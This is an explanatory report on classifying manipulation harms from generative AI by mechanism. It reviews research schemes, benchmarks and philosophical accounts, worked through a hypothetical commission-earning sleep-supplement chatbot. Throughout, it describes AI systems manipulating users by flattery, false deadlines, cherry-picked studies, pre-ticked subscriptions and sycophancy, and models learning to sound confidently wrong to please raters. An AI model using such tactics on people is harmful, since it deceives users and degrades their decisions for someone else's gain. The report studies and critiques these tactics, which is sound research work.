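# Classifying manipulation and persuasion harms from generative AI by mechanism

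## What do these classifications sort, and why by mechanism?

Generative AI systems, especially chatbots built on large language models, now advise people on purchases, health, money, careers and relationships, and this advice changes what people believe and do. Much of that influence is harmless or useful, but some is harmful, so researchers, developers and regulators need a way to sort the cases. Many sort them by consequence, such as whether the user lost money, fell ill or voted against their own values. A mechanism-based classification sorts them by how the system influenced the user, for example by flattering them, inventing a deadline or leaving out unfavourable evidence.

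*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed scheme of this kind. Most of its twenty authors worked at Google DeepMind. The scheme covers text that an AI system addresses to a person, and AI-generated text that one person uses word for word on another. It does not cover general lessons in how to persuade.

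### The family of influence

El-Sayed and colleagues start from a standard taxonomy that divides influence into three branches. Coercion uses incentives a person cannot resist, such as an imminent threat of violence. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist.

Persuasion then divides again:

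- Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.
- Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

Some scholars reserve the word "persuasion" for honest argument, while others include force and threats. El-Sayed and colleagues take a middle position and use it for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Mixtures are common. In their example, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body. A single label for the whole conversation would leave out either the rational persuasion or the manipulation, which is a good reason to label techniques instead.

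The taxonomy's branches also overlap, so it is better at defining terms than at sorting borderline cases. El-Sayed and colleagues set coercion and exploitation aside because they considered these capabilities largely hypothetical in AI systems. Yet their list of manipulative strategies includes threats, such as a system threatening to end the conversation unless the user complies, and their example of exploitation is an AI system that uses someone's poor command of a language to manipulate them.

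### Six ways to sell a sleep supplement

A hypothetical example illustrates the vocabulary. A shopping assistant, a chatbot inside an online store, earns its operator a commission on one brand of sleep supplement. A user who does not know this writes that they have slept badly for weeks and asks what might help. The assistant could send any of six messages to sell them a monthly supply.

| Message | What the user sees | Place in the 2024 scheme |
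|---|---|---|
| Trial evidence | The results of a relevant controlled trial, with the size of the effect and the side effects | Rational persuasion |
| Flattery | Praise for how carefully the user has researched the problem | Praise or flattery, which builds trust and rapport |
| False deadline | A warning that the price rises in ten minutes, which is untrue | Deception; the overview of techniques has no separate entry for false urgency |
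| Favourable studies only | Three studies that found a benefit, and no mention of two that found none | Cherry-picking, which alters how the choice appears |
| "Most people like you choose this" | A claim about what similar customers do | Social conformity pressure, a manipulative strategy |
| Pre-selected subscription | A checkout page with monthly delivery already ticked | Default rule, which alters how the choice appears |

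A fact-checker would catch the false deadline and perhaps nothing else. The three favourable studies may be accurate, most similar customers may really buy the product, and a ticked box contains no claim to check. The trial evidence example is complicated because the assistant also conceals its commission there, and some definitions of manipulation depend on that kind of concealment.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with a shop much like this one. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers of eBooks to pick one title from a large catalogue, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page put the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance.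 When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of participants in that group reported noticing any bias. Replacing the search page with a chatbot therefore did little by itself. The large increase came from how the model wrote about the books, which is what a mechanism-based classification sorts. The study covered a single session and a cheap product, so it doesn't show how well the same methods would sell something more expensive.

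### Sorting by harm and sorting by mechanism

Suppose each of the six messages persuades the user to subscribe. A classification by harm then puts all six in the same category, but the category depends on facts that aren't in any of the messages. If the supplement helps, there may be no harm to record. If it does nothing, the user has lost money. If the user has an untreated illness and puts off seeing a doctor, the harm is physical. El-Sayed and colleagues make the same point about an AI system that persuades people to count calories, which may help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight.

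The main practical advantage of classifying by mechanism is that it can separate the six messages before anyone has bought anything. A developer cannot know who will read an output or what will happen to them, but can inspect the output itself. One reason to look beyond outcomes when testing a model before release, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a follow-up study from Google DeepMind, is that the model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe at that stage.

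Classifying influence by mechanism reveals little about how harmful the outcome will be. Even honest argument can lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who is persuaded, for good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They therefore offer their scheme as a complement to rules about outcomes. A ban on content that encourages self-harm, for instance, works well in clear-cut cases and doesn't require a theory of how influence works.

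Researchers do not always distinguish the terms that recur in this literature. A *mechanism* is the route by which an output influences a person, such as building trust or altering how choices appear. El-Sayed and colleagues first define it as a psychological process, which places it in the user's mind, but later in the same paper they apply the word to the model's functions and attributes. *Model feature* is a clearer term for a property or behaviour of the AI system that contributes to a mechanism. Flattery is a model feature, and the trust it builds is the mechanism. Remembering what a user said last month is also a model feature, although a single message may not reveal it.

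A *manipulative cue* is narrower. It is an instance of a listed technique that a reader can identify in a single AI message, such as an appeal to guilt. Akbulut and colleagues count eight kinds:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means setting an out-group against the user's own
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
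- social conformity pressure
- false urgency or scarcity

They drew the eight cues from the 2024 scheme, prioritizing those that outside experts considered most important for tracking threats to a person's capacity to deliberate. The shopping assistant's false deadline and "most people like you choose this" both count as cues on that list, but flattery, selective evidence and the ticked box do not. An assistant could use only those three techniques and still have a cue rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless the reader knows which techniques the testers counted.

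### Why conversation changes the risk

Advertisers and salespeople used all of these techniques long before chatbots existed, but El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons for treating persuasion by generative AI as a new kind of risk.

The first is reciprocity. Unlike a printed advertisement, a conversational system can adjust its approach to each reply. If the user ignores flattery, the assistant can try setting a deadline, and if the user mentions a tight budget, it can offer a discount that does not exist.

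The second is duration. Over a long exchange, a model that can take the history into account can influence a user in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. The assistant might ask about the user's sleep one week, recall a bad night the next, and mention the supplement only in the third, so that no single message would look like a sales pitch.

The third reason is that people hold far too many conversations with AI systems for human reviewers to read more than a small fraction of them. El-Sayed and colleagues conclude that governance of these harms has to be precautionary, because nobody can count on a reviewer to notice a problem as it develops.

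A good human salesperson also adapts and can be patient. But Burtell and Woodside (2023) observe in *Artificial Influence* that an AI system, unlike a salesperson, does not tire and costs little for each further conversation. They also point to a commercial reason to keep people talking. The developers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for the number of turns per session. In an in-house study, it averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between humans.

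The evidence for the three reasons is uneven. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that AI output tends to persuade people more when their exchanges with the system are longer and more personal, which supports the argument from duration. Tailoring a message to its reader, which is similar but not identical to reciprocity, has had mixed results, with gains of about three percentage points in some studies and small or no effects in others. On oversight, software can now read what human reviewers cannot. Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label another model's outputs, to check every response in their conversations about public policy. Such automated review narrows the gap in oversight only to the extent that the judge is accurate.

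### From definitions to measurements, 2023 to 2026

Early work tried to define AI influence before anyone listed its techniques. In March 2023 Burtell and Woodside defined AI persuasion as a process in which an AI system changes what its users believe. They deliberately did not require intent, because systems can persuade by accident. Their example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want to convince him of it. They also imagined a virtual romantic partner that answers a question about dinner by naming a restaurant that pays for the mention, which is a small version of the commission case. Their definition is too broad to sort that case, since it covers both the trial evidence and the false deadline.

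Later in 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, proposed four axes for narrowing the idea down:

- incentives: whether changing the user's beliefs or behaviour would earn the system more reward in training
- intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning for that effect
- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the attempt
- harm: whether the person ends up worse off

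The four axes describe a system and its situation rather than naming techniques, so the flattering message and the ticked box could be classified the same way on all four.

The April 2024 scheme by El-Sayed and colleagues lists six mechanisms and the model features that contribute to each. They developed it by reviewing research from psychology, behavioural science, political science and the study of how people interact with computers and robots, and by holding workshops with academics from several disciplines. They described it as a starting point, not a complete inventory.

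In 2025, researchers went on to build benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure manipulative behaviour. DarkBench tests chatbots for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards choices that serve the provider and that users would not otherwise make. ChatbotManip covers eight manipulation strategies in four everyday settings. Google DeepMind also published its first results on harmful manipulation that year, alongside its Gemini 3 model. According to Bengio and colleagues, research attention shifted in this period from misleading content broadcast at scale to subtler forms of manipulation, such as emotional exploitation and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user regardless of what is correct.

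In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues set out the methods behind the Gemini results and extended them to 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They separated propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, which is how much an interaction changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. In one task, similar to the invented shop, participants who wanted to sleep better compared two fictitious supplements while a chatbot argued for one of them. One supplement was fast-acting but likely to leave them groggy in the morning, and the other was slower and gentler.

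Rival lists published in the same year start from different points. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, start with the hidden incentive, a goal the system pursues without telling the user, and ask whether that goal serves the user or someone else. They tested their taxonomy, PUPPET, in conversations with 1,035 people. Salvi and colleagues derived eleven strategies from their own transcripts, six that promote a product and five that disparage its competitors. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) applied an existing list to 6,000 simulated conversations to find out which techniques models use when nobody has asked them to persuade.

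*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) sorts fifteen strategies into three groups, according to whether they distort information, work on emotions, or hide a longer plan. It puts false urgency, such as the ten-minute deadline, in the emotional group, while the 2024 scheme classifies that deadline as deception. Two classifications presented as sorting by mechanism can therefore put the same message in different categories.

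By October 2026, Smith, Eslami and colleagues had built a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics during the conversation (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). It also keeps a running record, because small cues can build up over many turns. The labels come from PUPPET's seventeen tactics, which the designers sorted into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. They interviewed twelve people who tried a prototype and found that the three groups gave users a simpler vocabulary for what the chatbot was doing.

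## What separates manipulation from rational persuasion?

Any list of manipulative techniques depends on how manipulation is distinguished from honest persuasion, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish them with two definitions, which apply to a model's outputs, not to the model itself or the company behind it.

An output is rationally persuasive if it meets two conditions:

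1. It reaches users in a way that is likely to convince them to form, strengthen or change a belief, a preference or a behaviour.
2. It does so by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

An output is manipulative if it meets three:

1. It is likely to convince users in the same sense.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information.
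3. It does this in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and cognitive biases are the predictable errors they can cause. For example, most people give a loss more weight than an equal gain, so "don't lose your discount" may sell better than "get a discount".

Because El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions include the words "likely to", a tester doesn't have to show that anyone changed their mind, or that the model or its developer meant them to. They mention the sender's intent when they first describe rational persuasion, and they start from an account of manipulation that requires influence to be intentional and covert, but their own definitions require neither. A tester can therefore apply the definitions to a transcript without knowing anyone's motives, although "likely" is still a prediction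 about users, which a transcript alone may not support.

Without the third condition for manipulation, the second would cover almost everything. People rely on shortcuts constantly, and a chatbot that puts its most important point first takes advantage of one without making anyone's decision worse. Emotion is not a problem in itself either, since El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good deliberation includes relevant emotional information. Some influence is neither rational persuasion nor manipulation under these definitions. A cheerful tone, for example, may help convince a user without offering evidence or degrading the user's judgement.

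Akbulut and colleagues restated the distinction more strictly in 2026. In their version, manipulation *deliberately* circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. This puts intent back in the definition, although counting manipulative cues does not measure it. The shopping assistant that sends accurate trial evidence but conceals its commission lacks transparent goals, so its message is rational persuasion under the 2024 definition but not under the 2026 one. The message isn't clearly manipulation under either definition.

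### Four accounts of manipulation

Much of this debate began in medical ethics. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treated manipulation as nearly everything between reasoned argument and irresistible threats. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that this is too broad, because a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture would count as manipulating her students. Later writers have looked for a narrower definition.

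*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a person's decision by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. "Hidden" means the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Argument and coercion are both open, since people usually know when someone is reasoning with them or threatening them.

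Deception is one way to hide an influence. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that their mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a rational decision from a false belief. Framing a fact to favour one reading, or mentioning what everyone else has chosen, can hide an influence without a lie. On this account, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is visible and helps people think. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias, though the benefit might still justify it.

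Daniel Susser and nineteen others later wrote the 2024 scheme, which is also concerned with autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. The objection applies equally to the third condition of the 2024 definition.

Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it. Framing, defaults and subconscious cues bypass reason, often without the person's awareness, while social pressure, induced emotions and appeals to desire counter it, often with the person well aware of them. The same technique can do either. For example, someone who hears that 86% of people wear seat belts may buckle up without noticing why, but an employee whose boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers clearly feels the pressure.

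El-Sayed and colleagues cite this as a division of manipulation into two kinds, but Blumenthal-Barby drops the word "manipulation" because it already implies that an influence is wrong. She argues that whether an influence is acceptable doesn't depend on its category. It depends on whether the influence blocks options, whether the person knows about it and would accept it, and what they can reasonably expect from whoever is influencing them. Customers expect a shopkeeper to display the expensive goods prominently, but patients do not expect a doctor to frame a risk so that they will take a drug. The sleep assistant is hard to judge on this view because it is selling something, as a shopkeeper does, while answering a medical question.

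The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 proposal that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This explains why lying, distraction and inflated guilt seem to belong in the same category.

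Pressure fits this account less well, because a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have no false belief and no unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle therefore broadened the account to cover mistakes in general, including acting against one's own better judgement. Philosophers still dispute whether pressure works that way. They also disagree about whose standards determine whether a state of mind is faulty. Some, including Noggle in 1996, say that manipulators aim at a state they themselves consider faulty, while others require a state that is actually faulty. The second version is easier to apply to a chatbot, because its own standards are hard to establish.

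Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden and defines it as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to act, think or feel a certain way, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reason to do so. Manipulators need not want to mislead anybody, and would use a good reason as readily as a bad one if it worked. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

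### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues examined how to measure each of their four axes in an AI system, but did not choose between accounts like these.

A causal influence diagram defines an incentive precisely. It has separate nodes for the system's decisions, facts about the world and the reward that training optimises, with arrows showing what affects what. The system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

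Suppose a developer trains the shopping assistant on sales. The diagram is a single chain:

- message → user's belief about the supplement → purchase → reward

The user's belief lies on the path, so the assistant has an incentive to change it. Now suppose that a pharmacist scores each message for accuracy, without seeing how the user responds, and the developer trains the assistant on the score:

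- message → pharmacist's judgement → reward
- message → user's belief about the supplement → purchase

The message still affects what the user believes, but no arrow leads from that belief to the reward, so the incentive to change it is gone, replaced by an incentive to influence the pharmacist. Carroll and colleagues describe this problem in models trained on human ratings, which may learn to sound authoritative because raters approve even of wrong answers that sound confident.

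If the reward accumulates over many conversations, the assistant may also gain by changing the user now to sell more later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which cannot addict someone with one post but might with a long series of them.

The diagram is a limited test for manipulation. It shows the same incentive for honest trial evidence as for the false deadline, because both earn reward by changing what the user believes. Even with that incentive, a model may not manipulate, since training may never find a manipulative strategy. A model can also manipulate without any incentive, by imitating manipulative passages in its training data. The operator's commission appears in the diagram only if training rewards sales, and instructing a finished model to sell does not change the diagram.

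Carroll and colleagues define intent as behaving as if planning, and make no claim about whether the system has a mind. One proposal they review has four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another approach is to change the system's circumstances and see whether it adapts. For example, if flattery stopped raising sales and false deadlines started to, an assistant that switched to false deadlines would look as if it were planning. Researchers have not agreed on how much evidence is enough to show intent.

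Covertness is hard to measure by asking people whether they noticed the influence, because they can be wrong about how a system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For the shopping assistant, the comparison could be with a neutral chatbot, a competitor's chatbot or no chatbot. People's preferences also change without any AI system, and deciding which changes are bad for them is a value judgement.

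Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use incentives, intent and covertness, but not harm, to identify purposefully manipulative techniques. They warn that covertness is only a proxy for manipulation. The two usually increase together, but some manipulation is open.

### Five hard cases

The standard example of open manipulation is a guilt trip. In a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, which Klenk uses, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father thinks the city is too dangerous. He openly plays on her guilt, telling her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear" because he knows how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly play on guilt have usually tried to conceal the strategy and failed. They have only attempted to manipulate, because a person who notices an influence can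 take it into account. This reply is weak in Janice's case, because she could see what her father was doing and cancelled anyway.

Carroll and colleagues lean towards requiring that manipulation be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and does not accept it has been coerced. Neither description fits Janice well, but the requirement is attractive because, as Klenk acknowledges, the boundary between manipulation and coercion is hard to draw without it. He has to draw that boundary another way in his own account.

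The guilt trip is also hard for Noggle's account to handle, because Janice's father thinks she should feel guilty and so, by his own standards, isn't trying to produce a faulty emotion. He manipulates her only if the guilt is in fact excessive. The 2024 definition can cover the case because it doesn't mention covertness, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite Klenk's objection in a footnote. But in another footnote they distinguish manipulation from coercion by saying that manipulation relies on covert tactics.

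Frightening but true warnings raise a different difficulty, because they work on emotion but may improve a decision. Blumenthal-Barby classes vivid images of disease on cigarette packets as influence that doesn't work by argument, but thinks most people would accept them from an agency whose job is to protect public health. On Noggle's account, the images would not be manipulative, because fear of smoking suits the facts. The 2024 definitions also suggest that they are not manipulative, provided that they convey relevant information and do not cloud the smoker's judgement.

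An appeal to fear can be accurate and useful. For example, an AI sleep assistant might tell a user that weeks of bad sleep can be a symptom of a serious illness and that they should see a doctor. A tester who labels every appeal to fear as a manipulative cue would penalise the model for this good advice.

Blumenthal-Barby also imagines two doctors who show a patient the same graphic video of what could happen without surgery. One believes it will help the patient appreciate the consequences. The other thinks the patient is an idiot who can only respond to fear. Blumenthal-Barby finds the second case wrong because the patient senses the doctor's contempt, which damages their relationship. On Klenk's account, the first doctor wants the video to reveal reasons and the second doesn't care whether it does. A definition based only on the output has to treat the two cases alike.

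The fitness coach combines health evidence with body shaming. Labelling each technique separately deals with most of this case, but some individual techniques are themselves mixed. Blumenthal-Barby's example is a payment for joining a weight-loss programme, which gives people something to weigh up and also excites a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Massimo Renzo the view that a person can be manipulated into doing exactly what they have good reason to do, if the manipulator leads them to do it for the wrong reason. On this view, the coach's shaming could be manipulative even if the client starts exercising and is better for it, and even if the evidence alone would have justified that choice. Susser and colleagues would have more trouble condemning the shaming, since insults about someone's body are seldom hidden.

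True facts can mislead as well. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The 2024 definitions don't cleanly separate such cases from rational persuasion. The sleep assistant's three favourable studies are relevant facts, so the message arguably meets both conditions for rational persuasion. It also meets the conditions for manipulation if leaving out the two unfavourable studies misrepresents the evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues evidently think it does, because they list cherry-picking among their harmful mechanisms. But their definition of rational persuasion doesn't require the facts to be representative, and adding that requirement would remove the overlap.

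The last case is a model with no clear intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps those that lead people to buy or stay longer. It may settle on designs that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, while others keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate. Others say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or blame the designers for taking too little care.

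People, too, may manipulate without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something, together with recklessness about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend it. If people can manipulate without a conscious plan, a model's lack of one does not excuse its output. Klenk's account may suit the algorithm best, because we can recognize that a process selects messages purely by sales, regardless of whether they reveal reasons, without attributing a mind to it.

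### The six messages compared

The table applies each account to the six messages about the sleep supplement. It assumes that the user does not know about the commission, that the claim about other customers is true, and that the assistant picks whichever message sells best. The case is invented, and the verdicts are this report's own.

| Message | 2024 definitions | Hidden influence | Bypassing or countering reason | Faulty mental state | Carelessness about reasons |
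|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial evidence | Rational persuasion | Not manipulation: the user can weigh the evidence, though not the motive | Reason and argument | Not manipulation, unless the user takes the advice to be neutral | Manipulation |
| Flattery | Manipulation if it is likely to degrade the decision | Manipulation if the user does not recognise the tactic | Usually counters reason | Manipulation if the praise creates unwarranted trust | Manipulation |
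| False deadline | Manipulation, by deception | Manipulation | Urgency counters reason; the lie has no obvious category | Manipulation: a false belief | Manipulation |
| Favourable studies only | Manipulation, if omission counts as misrepresentation | Manipulation if the user could not easily discover the gap | Omission, a separate category | Manipulation: a distorted view of the evidence | Manipulation |
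| "Most people like you choose this" | Manipulation if it is likely to degrade the decision | Manipulation if it works unnoticed | Bypasses reason if unnoticed, counters it if felt as pressure | Depends on how relevant other people's choices are | Manipulation |
| Pre-selected subscription | Manipulation if it is likely to degrade the decision | Plausibly manipulation, like the cafeteria display | Bypasses reason | Unclear: the user may simply not think about it | Manipulation |

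The accounts agree most about the false deadline. They agree fairly well about the favourable studies, although Blumenthal-Barby puts omissions in a separate category and would still ask what the user could expect from a shop. Whether flattery and the claim about other customers count as manipulation depends on facts about the user that are not in the message, such as whether the user sees through the praise. The ticked box is the hardest case for Noggle, because a user who overlooks it may have no belief or feeling about the subscription.

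Klenk's account differs most from the others. If the assistant sends whatever sells best, even the accurate trial evidence is manipulative, because the assistant would have sent something false if that had sold better. This judgment seems harsh when the user received good information and could evaluate it. But the account identifies a real danger that a tester will miss by reading only the evidence message. To detect it, a tester could give the assistant a trial in which the supplement failed and see whether it still reports the result.

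## Does the harm lie in the process or in the outcome?

Suppose the sleep assistant's false deadline rushes the user into subscribing to a supplement. A month later, the supplement is helping them sleep well, and they are glad they bought it. Whether the assistant harmed them depends on what makes manipulation bad.

On the scheme of El-Sayed and colleagues, it did. They separate *process harm*, which lies in the way a system influences a person, from *outcome harm*, which follows from the belief or action that the influence produces. Combining this distinction with their two kinds of persuasion gives four cells:

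| | Rational persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Process harm | No | Yes: harm to autonomy, cognitive integrity or both |
| Outcome harm | Possible | Possible |

Both rational persuasion and manipulation can lead to harm. An AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. It might also manipulate someone into believing that they have no friends, and so drive them to self-harm.

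Outcomes are hard to govern because they depend on the person. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, calorie counting helps one user but harms another who is already underweight. To comply with a rule against harmful outcomes, an app that recommends calorie counting would need to know each user's weight, medical history and likely reaction. A rule about process would treat both users alike. It would allow accurate advice, so it would not protect the underweight user. If the app instead shamed both users into counting calories, the rule would prohibit both messages, including the one that led to a healthy weight.

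Process harm also depends on the person, though less than outcome harm does. El-Sayed and colleagues write in a footnote that arguments in a language or technical vocabulary the audience cannot understand are not rational persuasion and come closer to manipulation in disguise. A page of trial statistics could therefore be rational persuasion for a pharmacist but closer to manipulation for most customers.

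Akbulut and colleagues keep the distinction. For outcome harm, they require that manipulation change what someone believes or does, and that the change go against that person's interests. Their experiments test only the first condition. They use the rate of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm. For outcome harm, they use changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, partly because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm. Honest evidence can also produce such changes, so they call this second measure "persuasive efficacy". A high score on it does not show that the model harmed anyone.

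### A wrong that other considerations can outweigh

El-Sayed and colleagues describe manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action, although other considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Saving the city outweighs the wrong, but if the interrogator could have learned the location honestly, that would have been better, because the manipulation still counts against what he did.

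A weaker view is that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but in some situations the presumption fails completely and the interrogator has no reason to look for another method. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She argues that playing on an audience's emotions in a drama, or misleading an opponent in a game, is not wrong at all, while manipulation outside such settings is usually wrong to some degree.

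The choice affects what a tester should count. If manipulation is always wrong to some degree, an assistant that frightens a user into seeing a doctor has done something regrettable whenever the plain facts would have been enough. On Baron's view, an AI character that lies to a player in a mystery game has done nothing wrong, so a tester would have to not count its lies.

Wronging someone is also different from harming them. El-Sayed and colleagues connect the two by noting that, on many accounts, the process of manipulation does some harm in itself, and Akbulut and colleagues call it "pro tanto harmful". But suppose the user recognises the false deadline as a sales trick and closes the window. The message still meets the 2024 definition of manipulation, because it was likely to work. The assistant has arguably wronged the user by trying to deceive them, yet their reasoning is intact and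 it is hard to say what harm they suffered. Counting cues in a transcript therefore measures attempts, including some that damage nobody's thinking.

### The case for putting outcomes first

A *welfarist* holds that what ultimately matters is how well people's lives go. On this view, the user who now sleeps well has little to complain about. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) imagines a manipulator who knows everything relevant, never makes a mistake and cares only about the person being influenced. He argues that welfarists should celebrate such a manipulator, with the one reservation that people may be upset if they find out.

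Sunstein doubts that many real manipulators are like this. Drawing on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, he argues that people usually know more than outsiders do about their own situation, tastes and constraints. Manipulators override that knowledge, and choosing to manipulate people when they could have informed them suggests that they may be serving themselves. For a welfarist, then, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that generally works well but fails when the manipulator is both well informed and well meaning. The sleep assistant is neither, since it knows only what a few messages reveal about the user's health and it earns a commission. A hospital's assistant with access to the patient's records and nothing to sell would be a harder case.

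Welfarists can also point out that manipulation is common in advertising, political campaigns, friendships and families, and that much of it does little or no damage. Sunstein's examples include a car advertisement in which an attractive couple arrive at a glamorous party. He concludes that the costs of regulating manipulation in general would far exceed the benefits. Regulators need a threshold that separates puffery like the car advertisement from serious cases, and harm is an obvious one. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

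Sunstein draws a similar line in his later book, *Manipulation* (2025), where he proposes a moral right against manipulation but would limit the legal right to egregious cases in which people suffer real harm. His chapter *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) compares some manipulation to theft, giving as examples hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. The sleep shop's pre-selected subscription, unlike the shop's flattery, comes close to these examples.

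In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) calls for a clearer division between good and bad manipulation. He argues that good reflection is actively open-minded and serves the decision-maker's own goals, and that manipulation is bad when it is designed to prevent such reflection or the choice it would lead to. So a welfarist may have good reason to examine the process as a route to better choices, without treating a flawed process as a harm in itself.

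Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad. His definition includes the many small, non-rational ways people calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. Under a definition this broad, a chatbot that used a soothing tone with a nervous user would be manipulating them, and few people would object.

### What welfare leaves out

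The main reply is that people object to manipulation even when it benefits them. If manipulation were wrong only because it causes harm, the long argument about nudges, or designs that steer people towards better choices, could be settled by showing that they work. Most people don't find this enough. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) accepts this objection as well as the one based on harm. Following Kant, he says that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. He thinks Kantians and welfarists can agree that manipulation is wrong, but their agreement covers the ordinary cases, and they still disagree about cases where it benefits the person, such as the user who slept well.

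Massimo Renzo gives one of the more precise accounts of what that user could complain about. He argues that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends, rather than disabling it. The false deadline works because the user sensibly wants to avoid overpaying, and the assistant uses that desire to benefit the shop. Renzo argues that well-meaning manipulators also impose an end on someone, even if that end is the person's own happiness.

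Sarah Buss doubts that a loss of autonomy explains what is wrong with manipulation. She argues that a manipulated person still makes their own choice, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship often depends on it. Her first point is weaker when the manipulation involves deception. Someone who falsely believes that a price is about to rise has lost some of their ability to get what they want, which can reasonably be called a loss of autonomy.

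Manipulation can also protect a person's autonomous choice. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to have acted well overall, although an honest method would have been better. Defenders of the autonomy account can explain both judgements by saying that the friend briefly reduced the woman's autonomy but increased it in the long run.

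Both sides can more easily accept an exception for consent. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. El-Sayed and colleagues also mention demand for persuasive techniques in coaching and weight management. A rule that ignored consent would stop a coaching app from doing what its users asked for. This exception wouldn't cover the sleep assistant, because its user asked for advice without knowing about the commission.

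Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because the process is wrong in itself. For her view to hold, every wrongful case must infringe a plausible right, which may be difficult to find for something like a guilt trip.

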